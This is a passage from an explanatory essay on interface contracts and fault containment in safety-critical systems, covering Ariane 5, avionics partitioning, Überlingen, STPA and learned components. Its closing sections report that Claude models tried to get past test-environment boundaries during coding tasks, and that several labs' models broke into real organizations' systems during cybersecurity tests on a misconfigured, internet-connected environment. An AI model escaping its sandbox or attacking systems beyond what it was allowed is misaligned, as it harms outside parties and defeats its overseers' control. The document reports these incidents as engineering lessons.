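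Peter Ladkin, a specialist in computer networks, reviewed the dispute for the University of Bielefeld (1998). He thought Garlington's criticism was broadly correct and classed the failure as a requirements error, which a better programming method might not fix. He still supported requiring programmers to document the ranges they assume. If they also had to record that a conversion was unprotected, safety examiners would at least have something to question.

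The claim that contracts would probably have saved the rocket isn't justified, because the decision to omit the trajectory would have undermined the contracts too. Jézéquel and Meyer's general advice is still sound. ESA and CNES's independent inquiry board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive from equipment, and check each one against the restrictions on that equipment's use. This is close to what Jézéquel and Meyer wanted, and it doesn't require Eiffel.

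Garlington argued less convincingly that the developers might never have written the condition because they thought an overflow was unlikely. The developers had already identified and analyzed seven at-risk variables, so a rule requiring a written limit for each unprotected conversion would have added little work.

A contract between the rocket and the unit would also have worked better than a precondition inside the unit's code. In the formal theory, a component guarantees only what its contract states. If the rocket's engineers had given no maximum value, the unit's assumption that the value stays at or below 32,767 would have remained unproved, and the check of the composition would have failed. Someone would then have had to deal with the missing trajectory, although they could still have done so badly, by entering the figure from Ariane 4.

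### What the theory leaves open

The theory proves that if every part meets its contract, and the parts' combined contract refines the system's contract, the system meets its contract in every environment that contract covers. Engineers have to establish separately that each part meets its contract. Mars Climate Orbiter's interface specification gave the right units, but the program that wrote the thruster data didn't follow it, so comparing only the specifications would not have revealed the error.

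The calculation also checks only the properties that someone has written into the contracts. In the rocket example, the old pairing passes even if the orientation data arrive a second late, because neither contract covers delay.

A supplier can also make its contract easy to meet by assuming too much about the environment. If no real environment can satisfy the assumption, any product meets the contract. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond immediately to MCAS was less extreme, but it also reduced what the aircraft itself had to do. A formal composition would have required a guarantee that pilots would respond immediately, which nobody can prove.

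Circular reasoning causes another problem. Damera and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose sensors locate people accurately only if it turns slowly. Suppose the robot's controller promises to turn slowly only if the sensor reports are accurate. Each part's promise matches the other's assumption, but the robot could still turn quickly while receiving inaccurate reports. Neither part would have broken its contract, because both assumptions had failed. Under the composition formula, the pair's assumption excludes that behavior, but an engineer who only matched promises with assumptions could miss the problem.

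Adding a starting point and an order in time solves the problem. The robot starts at rest. At each step, the controller guarantees a slow turn if all earlier reports were accurate, and the sensors guarantee an accurate report if the robot has turned slowly up to and including that step. Neither can be the first to fail, so both guarantees hold throughout. This argument doesn't work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If two services each guarantee an answer once the other has answered, both can wait forever without violating either guarantee.

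A correct check can also become outdated before the client acts on it. Meyer gave the example of a client that finds room in a queue, only for another client to fill it before the first makes its call. The first client has done what its contract required, but its call still fails. Meyer concluded that preconditions may need a different interpretation when several processors share data.

### What computers can now calculate

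Several established tools can check contracts that engineers have written, including contracts about behavior over time. Calculating a new contract for a combined system or a missing part is harder, because the tool has to remove signals that pass only between the parts and express their effects in terms of what is visible from outside.

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) adds this ability to the open-source tool Pacti for a restricted kind of contract, which can describe starting conditions, rules that always apply and events that must keep recurring. In one example, an emergency braking system must leave at least 1 meter between the vehicle and an obstacle after the next second, but the vehicle's speed may differ from the commanded speed by up to 0.5 meters per second. If the obstacle is 5 meters away, the vehicle can travel at up to 4 meters per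 second, so the controller can safely command no more than 3.5. The quotient accounts for the vehicle's speed error in the controller's requirement, which an engineer working by hand might forget to do.

In one set of tests with true-or-false signals, removing two signals took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than 10 minutes. With numerical signals and linear formulas, removing up to eight took less than 0.8 seconds. These were artificial problems, so the times for an aircraft or a rocket could be very different.

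The method also gives up some precision to keep its results in a usable form. It errs on the safe side, so the requirements it produces may be stricter than necessary. In one small example, a workable requirement exists, but the method produces one that nothing can satisfy. An engineer who gets such a result therefore can't conclude that the parts are incompatible.

Contracts can also make large proofs more manageable. To prove that a system never reaches a bad state, researchers often look for an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the bad state. For a large system, this statement can become complicated because it has to account for every part at once. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, instead gave each component a contract and looked for a simpler invariant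 for each component. Together, these invariants formed an invariant for the whole system.

The researchers applied the method to a protocol used by the database company MongoDB and found an invariant with some human help. Existing automatic methods had been unable to handle this protocol. Dividing the system made this proof easier only because the contracts recorded what each part needed from the others.

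## Fault containment: partitioning in shared aircraft computers

A contract describes what one part is supposed to send another. Parts that run on the same computer can also affect each other by accident, for example by overwriting each other's memory or using up the processor's time. Aircraft designers faced this problem when they began moving functions from separate computers onto shared ones. Their main remedy is partitioning, which separates the functions so that a fault in one can't disturb the others through the shared resources.

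### From separate computers to shared ones

Traditionally, an airliner's autopilot, flight management system and displays each had their own computer, a design called a federated architecture. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a study for the FAA and NASA, Rushby (1999) explained that this design contains faults naturally. The computers share very little, so a fault in one is unlikely to spread, and designers can make each function tolerate bad data from the others.

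The arrangement is expensive because engineers install spare computers for each important function, typically bringing the total to at least four for the primary flight controls and three for the autopilot. A large airliner could have as many as 50 processors across its major functions. Because each processor serves only one function, a single faulty one could prevent takeoff.

The federated architecture contained faults by giving each function its own computer, but this made it harder to coordinate functions that needed to work together. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's pitch and the autothrottle controlled its engines, although a change in either affects the other. On some aircraft the two systems constantly disturbed each other, especially in turbulence. Rushby thought that such divisions were largely historical accidents and had led to the complicated autopilot modes that confuse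 pilots.

In integrated modular avionics (IMA), many functions share processors and networks. This saves equipment and makes functions easier to coordinate, but creates new paths for faults. A faulty function might monopolize the processor, overwrite another function's data or send commands to another function's equipment. According to Rushby, the Phobos 1 spacecraft was lost when data from a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. He also wrote that Clementine was lost after a software fault sent garbage over a shared data connection, and a device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters.

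### Rushby's standard

Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" for partitioning, under which a shared computer should contain faults as effectively as an ideal system where every function has its own processor and devices and every permitted communication has a dedicated line. *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, sets essentially the same goal.

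The standard doesn't require partitioning to protect a function from a broken processor, because a function with its own computer would have that problem too. Engineers still need spare hardware to protect against processor failures.

Rushby also gave a simpler version, in which software in one partition must behave and perform the same whatever the software in other partitions does. A supplier could then test its software on the real computer with the other partitions empty. But this version only works for functions that don't communicate, and some have to. For example, a navigation function is supposed to affect the display that shows its results.

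Partitioning also affects how much work certification takes. Aviation authorities require the most rigorous development, Level A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. If a maintenance log shares a computer with the flight controls and nothing separates them, a fault in the log could stop the controls, so the log has to meet Level A too. With partitioning, engineers can develop the log to a lower level, but the partitioning software itself has to meet the highest level required of any software it protects.

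Rushby recommended partitioning even between two Level A functions. Showing that software has no unintended effects is generally much harder than showing that it does its job.

### Separating memory and time

Partitioning in space mainly protects memory. The kernel, the small core of the operating system, sets up a table that allows each partition to write only to its own area, and a hardware unit checks each memory access against that table. To communicate, one partition writes to a buffer that another can read. Each pair needs a separate buffer, since otherwise one sender could overwrite another's message. Engineers also have to restrict devices that can write to memory while bypassing the hardware check.

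Time partitioning controls access to the processor. The kernel gives each partition fixed slots in a repeating schedule and sets a timer at the start of each slot. When the timer runs out, the kernel takes the processor back, even if the software has not finished.

Suppose three functions share one processor in a 100-millisecond cycle. Flight control runs from 0 to 20 ms, navigation from 20 to 60 and the display from 60 to 90, which leaves 10 ms unused. In the third cycle, 230 ms after the first cycle began, the navigation software gets stuck in an endless loop.

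With partitioning, the timer stops navigation at 260 ms, so the display starts on time, as does flight control at 300 ms. If the kernel can restart navigation in its next slot, navigation has new results by 360 ms.

Without partitioning, each function keeps the processor until it releases it, so nothing else runs after 230 ms. If a separate safety timer resets the computer one second later and restarting takes two more seconds, the computer is running again at 3,230 ms.

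| Function | Lost with partitioning | Lost without partitioning |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control | Nothing | 30 runs, or about 3 seconds of control |
| Navigation | One update | About 30 updates |
| Display | No runs, but one shows a position 100 ms older than usual | 30 runs |

The display still degrades slightly because it depends on navigation for its data. The same thing would happen if each function had its own computer, so the result meets Rushby's standard.

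Taking the processor back is not always enough. If navigation hangs while it has sole use of a shared device, the other functions might get their slots but be unable to use the device. Rushby's solution was to give each shared device to a separate partition that handles requests from the others. The kernel also has to be correct. A design fault in the Magellan spacecraft's kernel led to a loop that did nothing except reset the safety timer, so the timer never ran out.

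Fixed slots waste some processor time because engineers must make each one long enough for the slowest case. If flight control occasionally needed 25 ms, it could not use the spare 10 ms at the end of the cycle. Dynamic scheduling, which chooses each task at run time, is more flexible but makes it harder to prove that every task will always finish on time.

### Who has to show what

ARINC 653, an industry standard first released in 1997, defines how application software uses a partitioned operating system. According to *A Formal Specification of Operating System based on ARINC 653* (2022), the operating system repeats a fixed-length schedule that gives each partition one or more time windows. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) represents permitted communication as a matrix showing which partitions may send data to which others, much like an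 N-squared chart. The standard also requires a health monitor, as *On the benchmarking of partitioned real-time systems* (2020) notes.

Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing avionics software, quotes a warning that an operating system's compliance with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning. The standard covers the functions the operating system has to provide, but not the evidence that they work.

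DO-297, published in 2005, covers the evidence for certification and divides the work into tasks. EASA lets companies arrange the work differently if they meet the same objectives.

| Task | Who typically does it | What they need to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared computer | Supplier of the computer and operating system | The partitioning works, and the user guide gives the conditions for using it |
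| 2. Each application | Supplier of that application | How much time, memory and communication it needs, and that it meets those conditions |
| 3. All the applications together | System integrator | Everything fits, and the configuration gives each application what it requested |
| 4. Installation in the aircraft | Aircraft manufacturer | The system works in the aircraft, much as for any other equipment |

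The conditions in the user guide are called the usage domain. They resemble the declaration of limits that the Ariane 5 inquiry wanted from suppliers, and DO-297 also assigns people to check them.

In the example schedule, the integrator would add 20, 40 and 30 ms and find that they fit in the 100 ms cycle with 10 ms left. If a fourth supplier correctly showed that its software needed 15 ms per cycle, the integrator would still have to reject it or change the schedule. If it needed only 10 ms, the integrator could add it without repeating all the tests on the other three functions, provided that the partitioning was sound. DO-297 calls this property composability.

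Authorities accept separate evidence only in part. Rushby wrote in *Modular Certification* (2001) that aircraft are certified as a whole and that there was no established basis for certifying software components independently of the aircraft they will fly in. EASA has since allowed a shared computer to get its own authorization, which counts as evidence for Task 1, but the company applying to certify the aircraft still has to show that the computer suits its new use.

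The configuration also needs careful checking, because a wrong entry could give one partition access to another's memory even if both suppliers had done everything right. EASA wants companies to treat configuration data like software and assign it the same level as the component that uses it. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft revision of its 2013 guidance, also lists improper configuration as a concern.

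### When several cores share memory

*Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* (Matthews and VanderLeest, 2021) points out that DO-297 was written before avionics used multicore processors. These chips contain several processing units, or cores, that can run different functions at the same time. On a single-core chip, the partition running in the current time slot shares the memory only with any devices that use it. On a multicore chip, the partition may also have to wait while software on another core uses the memory. Regulators call a shared path through which one core can delay another an interference channel.

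Computer memory consists of banks that can work in parallel, but requests to the same bank have to wait for each other. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, measured the effect on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small general-purpose computer. In the worst case, a bank delivers 64 bytes every 60 nanoseconds, or about 1.07 gigabytes per second, compared with the memory's peak rate of 17.1 gigabytes per second.

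In one test, a program on one core constantly read from memory while programs on three other cores were designed to write to a single memory bank. The reading program took 88 times as long as it did alone. On a simulated chip with a different design, programs designed to interfere slowed it by a factor of about 2.1 to 6.2, depending on how they used the memory.

Suppose flight control normally needs 10 ms of its 20 ms slot. If it slowed down by a factor of 2.1, it would need 21 ms and miss its deadline. A factor of 6.2 would raise that to 62 ms, and a factor of 88 would raise it to 880 ms, almost nine full cycles. In each case, the timer would stop flight control for running too long, even though software on another core had caused the delay.

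The programs behind these figures were designed to cause trouble, and none of the hardware was avionics equipment, so the figures are not predictions for an aircraft. But in *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2020), VanderLeest and Thompson, who worked for Rapita, described a customer's eight-core system on which a single test program stalled the whole operating system by interfering with a cache, a small, fast memory close to the cores. They also cited a study in which an attack on a cache slowed a program 300-fold. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) reports that giving each function its own share of the cache doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because functions can still delay each other's access to it.

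One remedy is to limit how much memory traffic the other cores can generate. On the simulated chip, Sullivan and colleagues kept the protected program's slowdown below 10% by limiting three cores to a total of 53 megabytes per second, about 4% of what a single memory bank could deliver. When they applied the limit to each of the eight banks separately, the three cores could use up to 424 megabytes per second. Other programs then got 5.74 times as much done on average, with the same protection.

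The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) asks companies to identify the interference channels that could affect their software and verify that they have dealt with them. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) is the European counterpart. If a company shows that no partition can exceed its share of resources or its time allocation, whatever runs on the other cores, the FAA lets it test each application separately. Otherwise, the company has to test any software that is still exposed to interference while everything is running in the final configuration. The FAA also suggests considering a "safety net" outside the chip, in case the chip behaves unexpectedly. Its guidance doesn't cover systems that freely move software between cores during operation.

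It is hard to know whether a company has found every channel. *Assurance of Multicore Processors* (Jean, Mutuel and Soulat, 2020), a study for the FAA, noted that chip manufacturers give avionics suppliers only partial information. Each company involved may also see only part of the hardware and software. The study recommended considering interference when choosing the chip, since a poorly chosen chip may be impossible to analyze adequately later. VanderLeest and Thompson thought that testing every combination of memory accesses was computationally infeasible, so companies have to decide which channels matter and justify that choice.

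### Wrong data through a permitted channel

Partitioning can't stop a function from sending a wrong value to another function that is supposed to receive its output. Separate computers can't either, so a shared computer can meet Rushby's standard and still pass on the error. Rushby wrote that the receiving software has to assume the sender might put anything in their shared buffer.

Receivers can at least protect themselves against old data. Rushby described a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in which the sender states how long each value will remain accurate. If an engine's oil temperature can change by at most 1% of its range per second, and the receiver needs it to within 0.5%, the reading is good for half a second. The sender does this calculation because it usually has more information than the receiver about how quickly a measurement goes out of date. The scheme relies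 on the sensor being accurate to begin with.

Partitioning could plausibly have saved Phobos 1 and Clementine, because in Rushby's account of both cases, a fault spread along an unintended path. It might also have saved the first Ariane 5 by confining the overflow to an alignment program the rocket no longer needed, but only if the engineers had also dropped the rule that any error should shut down the whole processor.

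Partitioning would not have helped Mars Climate Orbiter, whose navigators received the thruster data in the right file but in the wrong units. Schiaparelli's guidance software was supposed to use the motion sensor's readings, and MCAS was supposed to use the angle-of-attack reading, which turned out to be false. In these cases the receiver needed a way to check the data, such as the comparison between two sensors that Boeing later added to the 737 MAX.

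## Systems of systems: failures in which no part breaks

Partitioning an aircraft computer requires a system integrator with the authority to reject a function that needs too much processor time. Some systems have nobody with that authority, because their members belong to different organizations and would keep operating if the larger system broke up. These systems can fail even when every member follows its own rules.

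### Members that nobody can order to change

Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, proposed two criteria for distinguishing systems of systems from other large systems. Operational independence means that each member could do something useful without the others. Managerial independence means that the members' owners actually run them at least partly for their own purposes. Size and distance don't matter. A missile is not a system of systems because its motor and body don't meet both criteria. An air defense network is one if different organizations buy and run its radars and missile batteries, even if they are all on one ship.

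Maier described three types of systems of systems, which differ in how much central control they have. Engineers have since added a fourth, "acknowledged", according to IEEE's *Systems Of Systems*.

| Type | Who sets the purpose | Who decides whether a member changes | Maier's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager | Often the central manager | Most air defense networks |
| Acknowledged | The members recognize shared objectives, under limited central authority | Each member's owner | None (added later) |
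| Collaborative | The members, by agreement | Each member's owner | The Internet |
| Virtual | Nobody | Each member's owner | A national economy |

The third column matters most for interfaces. SEBoK's *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, part of an online engineering reference, explains that the owner of a directed system may have the authority and money to require changes. In acknowledged and collaborative systems, an interface control document works more like a published standard, which members follow if it suits them. The group that writes the Internet's standards, for example, can't enforce them. The main sanction is that large network operators can refuse to carry traffic that breaks the rules.

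Maier advised standardizing only what is necessary and making cooperation worthwhile. The group behind the MPEG video standards specified how to decompress a video but not how to compress it. Any compliant player could then show any compliant video, and companies could still compete on compression.

Maier thought the worst trouble came when builders believed they had more control than they did. His example was the International Space Station, then under construction. The station needed a Russian component to stay in orbit, but NASA had limited influence over whether the Russian agency would deliver it on time. A design that could work without any one partner's component would have cost more. He accepted that systems of systems generally do cost more, because their members duplicate some of each other's abilities.

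### Two safe decisions that overload a supply

Emergent behavior is behavior of a whole system that appears only when its parts interact. It can be useful, as the World Wide Web was for the Internet, but it can also violate a limit that every part stays within.

Suppose two services share a 100 kW power supply that already carries 50 kW. Each service would add 40 kW. Each reads the current load, then switches on only if the new total would be 100 kW or less.

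| Step | Service A | Service B | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 50 kW, expects 90 | Reads 50 kW, expects 90 | 50 kW |
| 2 | Adds 40 kW | Adds 40 kW | 130 kW |

The rule is correct for a service acting alone. It also works if the two services take turns, because the second would read 90 kW, calculate 130 kW and wait. It fails here because the load can change between a service's reading and its action, the same problem as in Meyer's check for room in a queue. With ten such services, the load could reach 450 kW.

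Reading the load more often only makes a clash less likely. A shared ledger can rule one out if it checks and reserves power in a single step that no other service can interrupt. When service A reserves 40 kW, the ledger records a total of 90 kW, so it rejects service B's request.

Engineers could instead give each service a fixed quota of 25 kW, half of the spare capacity. The services would not need to communicate, but neither could add its 40 kW even when the other needed no extra power. Either solution requires both services to accept limits that someone else enforces, which may be hard to arrange in a voluntary system.

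### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. They had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart.

Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works independently of controllers. When two equipped aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS computers coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last 43 seconds.

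| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend | – |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend, and TCAS tells them to climb | TCAS tells the crew to descend, and they start about two seconds later |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | – |
| 22 | – | TCAS tells the crew to descend faster |
| 13 | – | The crew reports the descent by radio, but the controller does not hear |
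| 8 | TCAS tells the crew to climb faster | – |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Either source of instructions alone would have prevented the collision. Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but the investigators concluded that it would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

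The Tupolev's copilot pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The first time, the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. He didn't consider that the other aircraft was probably getting a TCAS instruction to descend. The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued instructions, because he depended on the crews to tell him by radio, and the Boeing's report overlapped with a call from a third aircraft.

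The crews had learned different rules. The Boeing's operator trained its pilots to follow TCAS. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, although it also prohibited maneuvers opposite to a TCAS advisory. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that both crews were following procedures as they had learned them in training. That is a little generous to the Tupolev's crew, given the prohibition, but their manual was a poor guide for an emergency because it supported two opposite actions.

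The aircraft and their TCAS units had no known faults, but the control room did. Maintenance work had disabled the on-screen conflict warning, which would have alerted the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. The direct telephone lines were also off and the backup was defective, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger about two minutes ahead could not get through. The Zurich controller was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. These failures allowed the aircraft to come so close, and the last two defenses didn't prevent the collision because the instructions conflicted.

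### What changed after the collision

A near-collision in January 2001 had been a clear warning. A Japanese controller confused two flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its TCAS told the crew to climb, but they kept descending toward another airliner, which was following its own TCAS instruction to descend. The crews avoided a collision at the last moment, and nine people on the 747 were seriously injured. Japanese investigators recommended that pilots always follow TCAS, but the recommendation did not reach the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, until a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

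In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says. ICAO strengthened its rules accordingly, effective November 2003. TCAS now takes priority in an emergency, so pilots no longer have to choose between it and the controller.

Engineers also improved the software's response when a crew does the wrong thing. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its instructions, but only after the aircraft had swapped vertical positions by more than 100 feet. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending together, so they never did. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and in simulations it reversed the instructions in time, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed. An improved version, 7.1, came out in June 2008. European rules gave aircraft with the previous version until December 2015 to upgrade, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS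 II version 7.1* (2012).

The new rule took effect in less than 17 months, while the software upgrade took more than 13 years to become compulsory in Europe for older aircraft. But the rule relied on every crew obeying it, so the upgrade was still worth having.

### Leveson's theory of accidents

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system. A part can be perfectly reliable and still contribute to an accident, because whether its behavior is safe depends on what the other parts are doing. She attributes accidents to inadequate control of the interactions between parts, and treats a part's failure as only one way that control can be inadequate.

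In her theory, every controller, whether a person or a program, gives commands, receives feedback and has a model of what it controls. In the Zurich controller's model, the Boeing was flying level. This became wrong when TCAS intervened, and no feedback reached him in time to correct it.

Her hazard analysis method, STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback returns. They then ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally work out what could cause each unsafe command. The third step uses four standard questions, which might give these answers for a controller's instruction to descend:

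| How could the command be unsafe? | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the situation requires it | The controller is busy at another screen |
| Somebody gives it when it creates a hazard | TCAS is telling the same crew to climb |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The aircraft are already too close |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The crew descends past the assigned altitude |

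The second answer describes the Überlingen conflict without assuming that anything is broken. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, analysts start with a component and work out what happens if it fails. In fault tree analysis, they work backward from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. They can include conflicting instructions in a fault tree, but only if they think of them.

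Studies comparing the methods have had mixed results. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques for safety-critical software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) had 21 students apply all three methods to systems that included aircraft collision avoidance. STPA produced more software safety requirements but took inexperienced analysts longer. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to a car's collision avoidance system and got similar results. Neither study shows whether the extra findings would prevent accidents.

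Critics often object that STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't rank scenarios by likelihood or show that a design meets a numerical target. Leveson replies that probabilities for software and human decisions are often guesses. Boeing's badly wrong prediction for the 787's batteries suggests that hardware figures can be unreliable too, but engineers with hundreds of scenarios still need a way to decide which to address first. STPA's results also depend on the diagram, so an analyst who left TCAS out would miss the conflict. As a general theory, STPA is hard to test because almost any accident looks like inadequate control in hindsight.

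### A formal condition for joint failure

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, asks when a group of AI agents can go wrong even though each acts reasonably on what it sees. The main theorem is that an agent with incomplete information can guarantee a valid action only if, whatever it observes, at least one action is valid in every situation that would look the same to it.

Suppose a controller's screen looks the same whether another aircraft is level or has just begun to descend. If "descend" is the right instruction only when the other aircraft is level, and "climb" only when it is descending, even a perfect controller can't be sure of choosing correctly. The controller has a safe choice if "follow TCAS" is right in both situations.

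When k situations look alike to an agent and no action is valid in more than one of them, choosing at random succeeds at most 1/k of the time in the worst case. The agent's chances of picking a valid action in each situation add up to at most 1, so at least one of those chances is 1/k or lower. Adding agents doesn't help if they only discuss what they already know.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions and doesn't explain how agents with enough information can fail together, which Heng treats separately. For example, agent A must use the same data format as B, B the same as C, and A a different one from C. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three. A known result from database theory is that checking pairs is guaranteed to be enough only if the connections between the agents contain no loops. Shared budgets are another case, and Heng proposes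 a ledger or quotas for them, as for the power supply.

Heng tested these ideas mainly with one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol.

| Task | What did not work | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Name the current version of a setting when the last change is hidden | More reasoning, or a second agent as a checker (12–17 of 40 correct) | Stating the current version (40 of 40 correct) |
| Keep a three-agent team within 20 command runs | Showing the team its running total (4 of 5 teams overspent) | Software that refuses the 21st run (none of 5 overspent) |
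| Merge data when each agent sees only part of it | Checking pairs (9 of 40 merges had a hidden conflict) | Checking the whole network (none of 40) |
| Redo a change that something has silently reversed | Checking each action against policy (average score 0.07) | Software that notices and tells the agent (average score 1.00) |

The first task had three possible answers, so guessing would get about 13 of 40 right. A companion study repeated the test with two Claude models on 80 new tasks. Both got all 80 right when they were told the current version and did worse than chance when they weren't. The weaker model usually answered as if the hidden change had made no difference.

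Some of the successes were guaranteed by design, since a team can't exceed 20 runs if software refuses the 21st. The more informative result is that seeing the total made little difference, as all five teams who couldn't see it had also exceeded the limit. Five runs of one task are too few to estimate how often this happens. The fixes also had drawbacks. Repairing the merged data, for example, reduced its average quality. Where an ordinary tool already tracked the relevant information, Heng's more general software did no better.

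In the merging test, when one agent saw all the data at once, none of the 40 merges had a hidden conflict. A single agent may therefore avoid some failures caused by divided information, if it can see everything relevant. But in the first task, a single agent was no better than a pair at naming a version that neither could see.

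## Learned components: operating limits that nobody has written down

Ariane 5's engineers could have written down the limit whose breach destroyed the rocket, because it followed from the size of an integer in the sensor unit's software. A trained model has no line of code that sets such a limit, because its developers adjust millions or billions of numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. The conditions in which it works depend on what those examples covered, and nobody can determine them by inspecting the finished model.

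### Why a trained model is hard to specify

A model usually gives an answer even when operating outside its valid range. A program trained to label road users as vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists will often choose one of those labels for a horse too, and the software that receives the label gets no warning. Developers can add a detector for unusual inputs, but Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that such a detector shows only that an input differs from the training data, not whether the system is still in conditions its developers approved.

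Good test scores don't show how a learned component will behave in new conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Models that scored about equally well on ordinary tests could behave quite differently in new conditions, such as on eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

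Updates cause further problems. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google observed that changing one input to a model can change how it uses all the others. They also warned that programs may use a model's output without its developers' knowledge, and that an update to the model can break these programs without anyone noticing.

More recent tests of AI agents show how much behavior can vary behind the same interface. In September 2026, Anthropic reported how often eight of its Claude models tried to get past the boundary of a test environment to finish a coding task. The rates ranged from 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Newer models generally tried less often, but Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, compared with 35% for the older Opus 4.8. A customer who replaced one model with another could send the same requests in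 the same format and get a component with different limits.

### The Uber test vehicle

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

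| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
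| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Each time the classification changed, the software that predicted her path discarded her earlier positions. So although she was steadily crossing the road, it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or traveling along the next lane.

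The path predictor relied on the classifier to keep an object's classification the same long enough to build up a history of positions. The classifier's uncertainty would have mattered much less if the predictor had kept those positions when the classification changed, as Uber's revised software does. The failure therefore came from both the classifications and the way conventional software used them.

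The car had enough time to stop. It was still about 74 meters away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and stopping from that speed takes roughly 42 meters under the limits Uber had set on automatic braking. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to stop within those limits. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, in case of a false alarm, and it gave the driver no alert during that second. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving.

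Uber was relying on the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with drivers' tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. Like Boeing with MCAS, Uber had made a person responsible for catching the system's errors without making sure that the person would catch them. The automated system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

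### A simulation that was connected to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during tests. In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither had known about the connection.

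The instructions were one side of an interface, and they contained a false statement about the environment. They also didn't list which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic thought a clear list would probably have prevented the incidents. Someone checking the network before the tests would have found the false statement without needing to know how the models worked.

Irregular told Reuters that an incident involving a Meta model had the same cause as Anthropic's incident, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organizations during tests with Irregular.

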